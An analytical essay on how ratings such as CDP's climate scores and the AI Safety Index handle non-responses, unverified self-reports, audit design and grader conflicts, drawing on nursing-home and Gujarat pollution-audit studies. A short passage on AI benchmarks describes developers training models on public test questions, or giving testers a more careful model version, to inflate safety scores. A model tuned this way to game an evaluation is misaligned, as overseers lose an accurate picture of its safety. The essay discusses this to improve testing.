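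CDP's 2024 guide deals with the last of these problems. An ordinary blank scored zero out of the points available for the question, but a blank on certain key data scored zero out of a larger number. This lowers a company's score more than the worst possible answer would, so even the worst company has a reason to reply. If CDP counted Brae's three blanks as 0 out of 45 instead of 0 out of 30, Brae's score would fall from 56% to just under 49%. Blanks could also limit the overall grade, because the provisional 2024 thresholds required 80% of the Disclosure points for a C- or higher, however well a company managed its emissions.

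The guide also says that companies answering "Yes" to most questions generally have more points available to them than companies answering "No", because different answers lead to different follow-up questions. CDP converts scores to percentages so that a company doesn't lose points for questions that aren't relevant to it. But a company can sometimes raise its percentage by avoiding follow-up questions it would answer badly.

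To use invented numbers again, suppose the pump manufacturer has 30 points out of 40 when it reaches a question about whether it has a target for its suppliers' emissions, and it has a weak one. If it says yes, the topic is worth 7 points and the company earns 3, for a total of 33 out of 47, or 70%. If it says no, it scores 0 out of 1, for a total of 30 out of 41, or 73%. It could say no without lying by dropping the target before the deadline.

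More generally, suppose a company has *N* points out of *D*. Answering "Yes" to the next question would earn it *a* points out of *d*, and "No" would earn it 0 out of *n*. "Yes" gives it a higher score only if (*N* + *a*)/(*D* + *d*) > *N*/(*D* + *n*). When *n* equals *d*, "Yes" is better if it earns any points. So if a topic matters for every company, "No" should add as many points to the denominator as "Yes" does. CDP can do this because its method allows separate scoring routes for the two answers. Whether "No" gives a higher score on a particular question depends on the points CDP has set for it.

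Whether a topic applies to a company should depend on facts the company can't easily change. CDP assigns its sector-specific questions according to the activities that bring in a company's revenue, so a pump maker can't avoid a question about factories just by saying that factories are irrelevant.

In 2024, CDP gave an F to companies that ignored a request to disclose. It now labels them "Did not disclose", a label it also applies to responses with too little information to score. The new label is more accurate, since CDP can't know that a silent company manages its environmental impact badly. But it leaves readers to infer that silence may be a bad sign, and Jin and colleagues found that many people don't make that inference. CDP could keep the label and still list these companies below D-, so that a buyer who sorts suppliers by grade finds them at the bottom.

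Under the 2024 rules, a company could also avoid an F by responding late. CDP gave late responders the status "not scored", so a company that expected a D- could submit its answers a day late and get no grade. More than 2,000 of the companies that disclosed in 2025 received no score. Most probably had innocent reasons, such as answering in a language that CDP doesn't score. CDP tells each unscored company the reason through its private portal. Publishing the reason would let readers tell whether a company missing from the public list was late, is appealing or was never asked, which they can't do now.

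### When an AI company does not reply

The Future of Life Institute e-mailed its survey on 20 April 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the four companies that didn't respond were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute uses public evidence to grade companies that don't respond, so they have less to gain by refusing. For example, refusing doesn't remove a damaging court case from the record.

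The Future of Life Institute gives 0 wherever it has no information on the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. Mistral, which says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it, averages 0.5 out of 10. DeepSeek, for which the institute found no policy at all, gets 0. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It handles missing submissions better in its table on a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Six of the nine companies had submitted nothing, and the institute notes there that three of those six, all Chinese, are not based in a G7 country.

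Some scores are based on old answers, such as xAI's average of 1.0 for its whistleblowing policy. Reusing an old answer is fair when a company has just been slow to reply, but if the ranking did so indefinitely, a company could answer well once, weaken its policy and never reply again. The ranking should show the date of any old answer and stop using it after one edition.

A company can also return the survey without answering much of it, because the instructions allow it to skip difficult or inconvenient questions. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both chose an option saying that nothing had changed since last year, which let them skip the 16 questions on whistleblowing. Google still got its 5.6 for policy quality, apparently because the institute already had its earlier answers, while Z.ai scored 0. But the survey engagement indicator records only that both companies submitted a response, as it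 does for Anthropic.

### Points for taking part

Survey engagement is one of ten indicators in information sharing, one of the institute's six domains. If the reviewers weighted those ten indicators equally, engagement would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade, and moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.07 to a company's average. xAI averaged 0.65 and needed 0.7 for a D-. With equal weights, returning the survey could have raised xAI's overall grade above an F, even if its answers had revealed nothing new.

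The objection to such an indicator is that it measures cooperation with the institute, not safety. A company can care about safety and still object to the ranking, even if taking part "shows that they care", as Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, though it didn't say that this was why it skipped the survey. A ranker also has its own interest in getting replies. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the previous edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". The number was again five in July 2026, out of nine companies instead of eight.

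If missing evidence already scores zero on each question, the engagement indicator penalizes a company a second time for refusing to answer. The case for the indicator is that public answers give critics statements to check, and a company should not gain by withholding them, but the zeros already lower its score. It would be better to print "did not answer the survey" beside the grade and leave that note out of the calculation.

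### Whether answering raises the score

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 on the four-point scale, against 0.58 for the other four. The engagement indicator is far too small to explain that gap. The survey may have revealed good practices that the institute would otherwise have missed, or companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. The lowest-ranked company that answered, Z.ai, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

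The Stanford index raises the same question. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports for the 2025 index, while the index team wrote those for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. IBM scored highest, and the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, were among the companies whose reports the team wrote. But a developer with little to disclose also has little reason to spend weeks writing a report, and the four low-scoring newcomers, none of which wrote their own, might have done badly whoever did the writing. Writing a report also did not guarantee a good result, since Meta wrote its own and still fell steeply.

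The 2024 edition provides better evidence that taking part can raise a score. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself, but in 2024 it asked developers to submit reports on the same 100 indicators. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and they attribute much of the 21-point rise in the average score to these disclosures. Selection may explain which developers agreed to take part, but the information they added was not public before.

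Those disclosures are real improvements in a transparency index, but in a safety survey, disclosing a test the company was already running may not make anyone safer. A ranker could score every company twice, first on public evidence gathered by the ranker's staff and then with whatever the company added, and publish both scores. Readers could compare all the companies on the first score and see from the second how much each had gained by answering. CDP could not do this for 20,000 companies, but in 2025 the Stanford team would have had to compile only seven more reports.

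## Checking what companies report

CDP stated in its 2024 scoring guide that neither it nor its scoring partners verify the information in any individual response. The Future of Life Institute says that for its AI Safety Index, it cannot independently verify what each company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

CDP's 2026 guidance describes the same practice in softer terms. CDP still scores only what companies submit, tells them to make sure it is accurate, and promises "multi-layered quality assurance". Under the 2024 guide, such checks were meant to ensure that different scorers applied the rules in the same way, so they would catch a scorer's misreading of an answer but not an answer the company had invented. According to CDP's *FAQs*, software now does most of the scoring, and trained partners help with written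 answers. CDP waits until the final leadership level to consider significant activities that a company left out of its response.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose the pump manufacturer is thinking of claiming that an auditor checked its emissions figures, although nobody did. Let G be what the better grade is worth to the company, p the chance that someone audits the claim, d the chance that the audit detects the lie, and L everything the company loses if it does. A company that cares only about money will make the false claim when

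G > p × d × L.

If the ranker audits one company in ten and an audit detects eight out of ten false claims, p × d is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. L must then exceed 12.5 times G to deter the company. If the better grade would win an order worth €40,000 in profit, the company must stand to lose more than €500,000.

Few rankers can impose a loss of that size. If the ranker only takes back the grade, the company loses at most what it gained, so it can expect to gain from lying unless the ranker detects every false claim. Banning the company from the ranking for k years as well raises L to (1 + k) × G, where G is the value of each year's grade. The ban would have to last 12 years if p × d is 0.08, but only two years if it is 0.4.

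Rankers also need to be careful about raising the penalty L, because auditors make mistakes. If auditors check 100 honest companies and wrongly accuse 2% of them, two companies suffer the full penalty. A good appeals process becomes more important as the penalty grows.

The condition leaves out that many managers won't lie even when they would gain from it, and that some who do lie misjudge the risk. But it lets a designer compare different kinds of checks. A simple automatic check that covers every company and detects one false claim in ten has a p × d of 0.1, which is slightly better than a thorough audit of one company in ten.

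### Choosing whom to audit

A ranker that can afford to audit 100 of 1,000 companies could choose them at random, giving each a 10% chance of an audit. It could instead focus on companies that look suspicious, such as those whose scores jumped in a year without an obvious reason.

Suppose 200 companies look suspicious and 60 of them have made a false claim, as have 40 of the other 800. Auditing 100 companies at random would reach about ten of the 100 that made false claims and detect eight. If the ranker instead spent 80 audits on the suspicious group and 20 on the rest, it would reach about 25 and detect 20. The chance of an audit, p, would rise to 0.4 for suspicious companies and fall to 0.025 for the rest. A loss of just over three times G would then deter a suspicious company, but the loss would have to exceed 50 times G to deter any other.

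Targeting audits at suspicious companies catches more false claims but weakens the deterrent for the others. If the ranker used all its audits on the suspicious group, no penalty would deter the rest, and a company that worked out the selection rule could stay just outside that group. Some audits should therefore always be random. Random audits also let the ranker estimate how common false claims are. If 100 random audits catch eight companies, and audits detect 80% of those making false claims, then probably about 10% of all companies are making them.

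Audit targeting should take into account how much a company could gain from a false claim, as well as how suspicious its response looks. Rearranging the condition for deterrence gives p > G / (d × L), so a company that gains more from a false claim needs a higher chance of an audit. A company just above the threshold for an A has more to gain from one invented answer than a company in the middle of the C range, so it should get more attention even if nothing in its response looks odd.

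Ranking more companies also requires more audits. If L were ten times G and audits detected 80% of false claims, p would have to exceed 12.5%, which for CDP's 20,000 companies means more than 2,500 audits a year. The Future of Life Institute could audit all nine of its companies, if they agreed, and L would then only have to exceed 1.25 times G.

### How audits can make companies say less

In *Greenwash* (2011), Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled a company that knows its environmental successes and failures and chooses which to disclose. A campaign group may audit the company and punish it for reporting only the successes. Under some conditions, the threat of punishment leads the company to stop reporting its successes as well.

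The threat of an audit can lead a company to report less. Suppose a pump manufacturer has cut emissions at one factory and polluted a river at another. Reporting only the cut is worth 60 to its reputation, reporting both is worth 40, and reporting nothing is worth 45, since some readers will assume that it has no data. Without audits, it reports only the cut. If the threat of an audit adds an expected loss of 20 to reporting only the cut, that option is worth just 40, so the company does best by reporting nothing, and readers don't learn about either factory.

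To prevent this, the ranking also has to penalize silence. If scoring missing answers as zero lowers the value of silence from 45 to 20, the company will report both factories once the expected loss from selective disclosure exceeds 20. Lyon and Maxwell also saw a case for policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems. A company with such a system probably knows its own results, so it can't easily pass off silence as ignorance.

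Penalties should also depend on what the company did. A company that finds a mistake in its own figures and corrects it before an audit should lose the points but face no further penalty. Otherwise its lawyers will advise it to leave the mistake uncorrected, or to report fewer figures next year.

### Cross-checks and documents

The easiest check is to compare a company's answers with each other, as CDP does for some questions. CDP's (2024) essential criteria for climate change use the same idea. To get an A, a company had to report a public plan for bringing its business into line with 1.5°C of warming. In separate answers, it also had to report that a manager was responsible for developing or carrying out the plan and that the board, if it had one, oversaw it.

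Software can run these comparisons on every response, so p is 1. The comparisons catch careless companies and those whose departments filled in different parts of the form without talking to each other. They rarely catch a company that coordinates its false answers, and a consultant who knows the methodology can make sure those answers agree.

Supporting documents are harder to invent than unsupported claims, but someone has to read them. Under CDP's 2024 criteria, a company that tried to influence laws affecting the environment could get an A only if it attached a public commitment or position statement saying these efforts would be in line with the Paris Agreement. The attachment proves that the company made the commitment, but someone would have to look at what its lobbyists asked legislators to do to find out whether they follow it.

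Publishing companies' responses makes them easier to check, because rivals, journalists and former employees can compare the claims with what they know. In 2024, CDP required a public response for a grade of A- or better. But CDP limits access to the responses, which reduces the number of people who might notice a false answer.

Software may reduce the work of checking documents. In 2026 CDP began introducing a tool that uses a company's annual reports and other documents to suggest questionnaire answers, which the company can edit or ignore. After the deadline, CDP could use similar software to compare the final answers with the same documents and flag any differences for a person to review. This would catch a company that reports different emissions figures to investors and to CDP, but not a company that reports the same false figure to both.

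A ranker can leave out a question when it has no workable way to check the answers. In 2024, for example, CDP postponed an essential criterion on net-zero targets until it could make the criterion robust.

### Nursing homes and their payrolls

Records that a company keeps for another purpose are often better evidence than documents it writes for a ranking. A factory's electricity bill is an example, because the supplier calculates it and the factory has to pay it. The clearest evidence of such records' value comes from American nursing homes.

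Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. As Florida Atlantic University describes the system, a home's base score came from an on-site inspection, while two further scores, for staffing and quality of care, relied on information the home reported itself. Overall ratings climbed as the self-reported scores rose. The homes may have hired more nurses and treated residents better, or they may only have learned to report in ways that raised their scores.

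Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, count 15,700 nursing homes in the United States, where nearly two million Americans spend an average of 835 days. Brookings, which published the report, explains that a home with an average inspection result of three stars could raise its rating to five through its own reports. A family choosing a home might never learn that inspectors had found it average.

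*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied 1,219 nursing homes in California between 2009 and 2013 to separate real improvement from inflation. It compared their star ratings with financial data that the homes had reported to one state agency and with patients' complaints recorded by another. Homes whose ratings rose tended to earn higher profits, which gave homes a financial reason to inflate their scores. The complaints were evidence of quality that didn't come from the homes. If a home's care had improved as much as its self-reported scores suggested, its residents should have had fewer complaints.

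The researchers concluded that some homes were inflating their reports. Using a prediction model, they estimated the share at between 6% and 8.5%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive, or roughly 73 to 104 of the homes they studied. The model identifies homes that are likely to have inflated their reports, but it doesn't prove that any particular home did. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since some residents are too ill to complain and have no family to do it for them.

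Even so, estimates like these can help an inspector decide where to look. NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017) says the team also analysed which characteristics distinguished the likely inflators. Larger and for-profit homes were more likely to be among them, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*. The researchers suggested that Medicare base an audit on their work, which would be risk-targeted in the way described above.

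Medicare later changed where the staffing data came from. Homes had been reporting their staffing on a form at inspection, for a short period that inspectors rarely checked. They now had to submit daily hours for every member of the nursing staff, from payroll and other records that Medicare could audit. Medicare began using this data for the star ratings in 2018. That summer, Jordan Rau reported in the New York Times that most homes had fewer nurses and aides than they had told the government. In *Health Affairs* in 2019, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski reported large day-to-day swings in staffing and low staffing at weekends, which data from a short period could not have shown.

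Payroll data works better because a false entry affects other records. A nursing home that invents a nurse has to explain where her wages and taxes went. It can still exaggerate in other ways, such as by recording a nurse who spends the day on paperwork as caring for residents. Payroll records also don't measure how well nurses do their work, and homes continued to supply much of the data behind the quality score themselves. After getting better evidence on one question, a ranker should watch the questions that still depend on the company's word.

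Other rankings could use similar records. The pump manufacturer could submit its fuel bills, which its accountants already keep for taxes. An AI developer that claims to have tested a model for three weeks before launch could submit the computing logs for those weeks. The ranker doesn't have to publish the records, which may contain trade secrets, as long as someone outside the company can compare them with the claim.

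### What an auditor's opinion covers

In outside assurance, an audit firm checks the company's figures and gives a formal opinion on them, usually at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the figures are correct in all material respects. It might visit some of the pump maker's factories, read the meters and trace a sample of entries back to the fuel bills. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking staff how they compiled the figures and looking for odd changes since last year. It then states only that it noticed nothing to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

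The two opinions can look alike in a press release, but reasonable assurance is more likely to detect a false figure than limited assurance. Suppose limited assurance detects three false figures in ten and reasonable assurance detects eight. To deter a company that has to get an opinion every year, the loss must be more than 3.3 times G under limited assurance and more than 1.25 times G under reasonable assurance. A ranker that accepts both should publish which one each company has. Auditors also disregard errors they consider too small to matter. If the auditor sets that limit at 5%, a company that emits 20,000 tonnes could understate its emissions by nearly 1,000 tonnes and still get a clean opinion.

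CDP makes outside verification a condition for its top climate grades. It treats emissions from a company's own fuel use and processes as Scope 1, emissions from the energy it buys as Scope 2, and emissions from its suppliers, customers and other activities in its value chain as Scope 3. In 2024, companies had to meet these minimums:

| Emissions | Verified share needed for A- | Verified share needed for A |
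|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 95% | 100% |
| Scope 2 | 95% | 100% |
| Scope 3 | Verification in place for at least one category | At least 70% of at least one category |

The criteria refer to the scoring methodology for what counts as an acceptable verification statement. Verification wasn't an essential criterion for grades of B and below.

These requirements seem to have changed little since. *Reflections on CDP Performance in 2025*, by the CDP-accredited consultancy EcoAct, lists verification of 100% of Scope 1 and 2 emissions among the hardest requirements for an A. For 2026, CDP introduced no new essential criteria and made only limited changes to existing ones, according to KPMG's *CDP releases 2026 questionnaires and deadlines* (2026). CDP also began accepting emissions verification done under standards that EU member states have approved for the EU's sustainability reporting rules, so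 a European company can use one audit for both.

It makes sense to require the most evidence where a better grade is likely to be worth most, but the requirement covers less than "100% verified" suggests. Suppose the pump manufacturer emits 20,000 tonnes in Scopes 1 and 2, its staff's business travel adds 1,000 tonnes, and the electricity customers use to run its pumps adds 900,000. Under the wording of the 2024 criterion, the company could choose travel as its verified Scope 3 category. An auditor would then check 20,700 of 921,000 tonnes, or about 2%.

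The coverage of a company's figures matters as much as the percentage an auditor verifies. If a company left one of its four factories out of its emissions accounts, an auditor could still verify 100% of the reported emissions. For an A grade, CDP accepted Scope 1 and 2 exclusions only if the source wasn't relevant or the company had recently acquired or merged with another. Its 2024 criteria set no such limit for an A-.

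An audit of last year's emissions also leaves out the forward-looking statements that Callery studied, but the auditor could check whether the company met targets already due. Even the best procedures depend on the auditor's willingness to report what it finds, and reporting problems is harder when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

Inspection gives the strongest evidence and usually costs the most. An inspector can count the nurses on a ward or see whether the electric furnace is running. The United States can inspect its nursing homes because governments pay for the inspections and inspectors have a legal right to enter. CDP has no such right. It also grades more companies than there are American nursing homes, and many of those companies have dozens of sites. It could still inspect a few sites each year by making the companies' agreement a condition of keeping an A. The visits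 should be unannounced, since a manager who knows the date can prepare.

### What outsiders can check about AI companies

AI developers offer less to inspect physically than factories or hospitals do, but outsiders can check some of their claims more easily than CDP can check a factory's emissions. Anyone can read a published safety framework. The bodies that run voluntary schemes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, can confirm which companies have signed up. Outsiders can also test a released model instead of relying on the developer's description of it.

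The AI Safety Index uses such tests in its current harms domain. It takes results from HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both run by Stanford researchers, from another academic benchmark called TrustLLM, and from tests selected by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and these cover things like whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Developers don't supply the results, so they can't simply invent good ones.

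Developers can still prepare for the test. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them and raise the score without making the model safer in other situations. Testers can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. They should also use ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't give them a more careful version. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a floor, since they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots and people's growing dependence on AI.

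Much of what matters for safety happens before release or stays inside the company. A developer may let its own staff use a model for months before customers see it, and only the company knows what the model did in that time. Three questions in the institute's survey cover this internal use, but the institute has no way to test the answers. Security is even harder to assess. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so the institute leaves this out and looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could do well on this measure by testing whether its model can break into other people's computers, while protecting its own computers poorly.

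Sometimes even the company doesn't know how a customer used its product. Journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, though he maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines. An auditor inside Anthropic could confirm what its contract allows, but would need the military's cooperation to find out how it used the system.

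The table lists five claims an AI developer might make, roughly in order of how hard they are to check.

| Claim | How someone outside could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| We have published a safety framework | Read it | Whether staff follow it |
| Our model refuses dangerous requests | Test it through an ordinary customer account | How versions used only by staff behave |
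| Outsiders tested the model before release | Ask the testers what access they had and for how long | Findings that a contract forbids them to share |
| We monitor the models our staff use | Inspect the logs under a confidentiality agreement | Activity that the company doesn't log |
| Our model weights are safe from theft | Try to break in, with the company's permission | Weaknesses that the testers don't find |

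To check the last three claims, the ranker needs someone's cooperation. An inspector could read the logs at the developer's office and tell the ranker only whether the claim was true, so the ranker wouldn't have to see the secrets itself. Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to third-party audits. The institute counts this in Anthropic's favour, but complains that companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Until such audits are common, the ranking should state beside each score whether it is based on the company's word, a document or an outside test.

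Employees are the other source of evidence about what happens inside a company. Suppose 50 people know that a claim is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a journalist or regulator. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If agreements not to criticise the company reduce each person's chance to 0.5%, the figure falls to about 22%. In practice people influence each other, so the real numbers could be higher or lower. But a ranking whose compilers can't inspect companies should still include whistleblowing indicators, because silencing staff makes all of a company's other claims less reliable.

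### When a false statement breaks the law

The ranker can't fine a company for a false answer, but a court can if the answer breaks the law. L then includes penalties, legal fees and perhaps the cost of settling with investors who relied on the answer. Companies could face legal penalties for misreporting the toxic emissions data that Chatterji and Toffel used.

Rankers can easily make use of such laws. CDP could require the pump manufacturer to use the emissions figure from its statutory report, rather than asking for it in a new form. The company would then have to answer to the regulator as well as to CDP for a false figure. Where no statutory report exists, the ranker could ask a named executive to sign the response and publish the signature. This doesn't create a legal penalty everywhere, but it makes it hard for the executive to blame a junior employee for the answer later.

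For AI developers, the most relevant law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

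The wording isn't limited to official filings, so it could cover an answer in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The fine is small for companies of this size. If the chance of an investigation proving the lie were 8%, the expected fine would be at most $80,000 per violation, far less than a large developer might earn by launching a model a week earlier. Bad publicity and the lawsuits that could follow a proven violation probably matter more. The law is also too new to have much of an enforcement record, if any, so developers can only guess how likely an investigation is.

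The law protects some of the index's answers better than others. It covers false statements about catastrophic risk but generally not those about user privacy or military contracts, though other laws may apply to them. California could also collect a penalty more easily from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their headquarters there, than from DeepSeek in China. The same survey answer can therefore deserve more trust from one company than from another. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions in SB 53 and in similar laws from New York and Illinois, as background rather than as a grading rule. It could also tell them which answers would expose each company to a penalty if false.

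Liability can also have the effect that Lyon and Maxwell described, because a developer that could be penalised for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one that is hard to break. "We test every model before staff use it" might become "we aim to test models where appropriate". The institute already criticises some frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, though many were vague before the law took effect. A ranking can counter this by giving no points for statements that no evidence could disprove.

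## Keeping auditors and graders independent

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who points out a false figure may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. A ranker has a similar problem if its graders do business with the companies they grade, or hope to.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the harm done when companies hire their own auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The plant hired the auditor, and the two agreed on a price.

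The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all said the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

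The economists and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

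In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The published formula adds up the differences for several pollutants, so an auditor could apparently offset a low reading for one pollutant with a high reading for another. A ranker who copies the bonus should add up the absolute differences instead.

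### What the repeat measurements found

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat readings would also have bunched just below the limit.

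Across all pollutants, about 44% of the repeat readings at these plants were over the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' readings were. Under the new system, the figures were about 39% and 33%. The auditors' count of violations rose from about a third of the colleges' count to more than four-fifths. For a company audited every year, that would cut the loss needed to deter a false claim from nearly three times the gain to about 1.2 times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

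About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

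The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They cut the most because the board was much more likely to threaten them. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits changed what plants did where the board was likely to act on the results, so a ranker can't expect much from better audits if a bad result hardly affects a company's grade.

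Some evasion continued under the new system. Some auditors invented readings just below the limit, and in both years about three plants in ten submitted no audit. Under the old system, the plants that submitted no audit seem to have included some of the dirtiest.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, and later the bonus, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

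Some of the changes might also do little on their own. If auditors were paid more but nobody repeated their readings, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If readings were repeated but auditors weren't assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. If auditors were assigned at random but the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, they still couldn't afford to take all the samples.

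When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the old one. The bonus may have contributed to this rise, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that winter could also have contributed.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. This let the researchers rule out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. A ranker who wants honest audits should therefore focus more on how it hires audit firms than on finding honest ones.

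Gujarat adopted a version of the system statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither regulators nor auditors can influence who audits a plant, and each plant pays a fixed cost. Plants are paying for their audits again, but they can't use the payment to reward a lenient auditor.

### A similar system for CDP

A company already needs outside verification of its emissions to get an A for climate from CDP. CDP could keep a list of approved verifiers, assign them at random, charge each company a fixed fee based on its size, and pay a second firm to recheck one audit in five. Even if all 899 companies on the 2025 A List needed a climate audit, there would be only about 180 rechecks a year. These rechecks would also be easier to arrange than those in Gujarat, because the second firm could recalculate last year's emissions from the same fuel bills at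 any time.

Cost is one objection. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of Gujarat's new system at $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on equipment to cut pollution, and its benefits at $7,300. Auditing a multinational with sites in 30 countries costs far more, and a new auditor needs months to learn its accounts. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A three-year assignment would give the auditor time to learn the accounts without having to please the company to keep the job.

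CDP also lacks the board's legal powers, and some companies would give up their A rather than accept an auditor they did not choose. The gain might also be smaller, because a global audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small laboratory in Surat. But the researchers doubt that reputation is enough, citing a recent American case in which a few large firms dominated a market and still produced unreliable reports.

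### Consultants who also score

CDP relies on accredited outside firms for part of its scoring. Some of these firms also advise companies on environmental reporting, so a firm could score its own client's answers. CDP has a policy to prevent this, which it published with its 2024 scoring guide.

Before a firm starts scoring, it has to tell CDP whether its batch includes any of its clients, funders or competitors, and whether it helped any of the companies prepare or check a response. If it did help, CDP gives that response to another firm. If the firm does other work for a company that could affect its objectivity, it may still do the scoring, but CDP reviews all or some of those responses. CDP ends its relationship with any firm it finds to be scoring unfairly. The CDP staff who write the scoring rules don't manage relationships with companies.

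The ban covers the most obvious conflict but leaves several others. Suppose a consultancy earns €300,000 a year from designing the pump manufacturer's carbon accounting system. If it didn't help with the manufacturer's CDP response, it can score that response, and CDP might not check the score. The consultancy can also score a company this year and offer it paid advice next year, because the policy sets no waiting period. And it doesn't have to tell CDP that its batch includes a client's main rival, because the disclosure rule covers only the consultancy's own competitors.

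CDP also relies on the scoring firms to report their own conflicts of interest, much as it relies on companies to report their own emissions. It could check the firms' reports by asking each company, in the questionnaire, who had advised it in the past three years. A consultancy could then hide a client only if the client also left the consultancy out of its answer.

The policy bars CDP and its scoring firms from accepting money from any funder whose aims include influencing scores. Few funders would state that aim, and a scorer may be lenient towards a generous funder without being asked. A cap on the share of income that may come from any one graded company would be easier to enforce.

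Software now does most of CDP's scoring, so a biased scorer can help a client less than these gaps suggest. But people still judge many of the written answers at the upper two levels. CDP could have two firms score a random sample of these answers, without telling either firm which answers are in the sample, and then compare the points they give.

### When the rating agency wants other business

Commercial ties seem to affect ratings. Moody's and S&P, which sell credit ratings to companies, bought the ESG rating businesses Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that companies that were already paying clients of Moody's or S&P then received higher ESG ratings than other companies. The effect was larger for clients that did more business with the new owner.

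The timing makes this evidence fairly strong, because if good companies bought more services and also deserved better ratings, their ratings would have been better before the purchases too. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

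The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation, 2024/3005, requires rating providers to protect their ratings from outside influence and to prevent, manage and disclose conflicts of interest, including those of their staff. A provider that also sells consulting, credit ratings or audits must do so through a separate legal entity. For some other lines of business, internal safeguards can be enough. The regulation doesn't stop a company from paying for its own rating.

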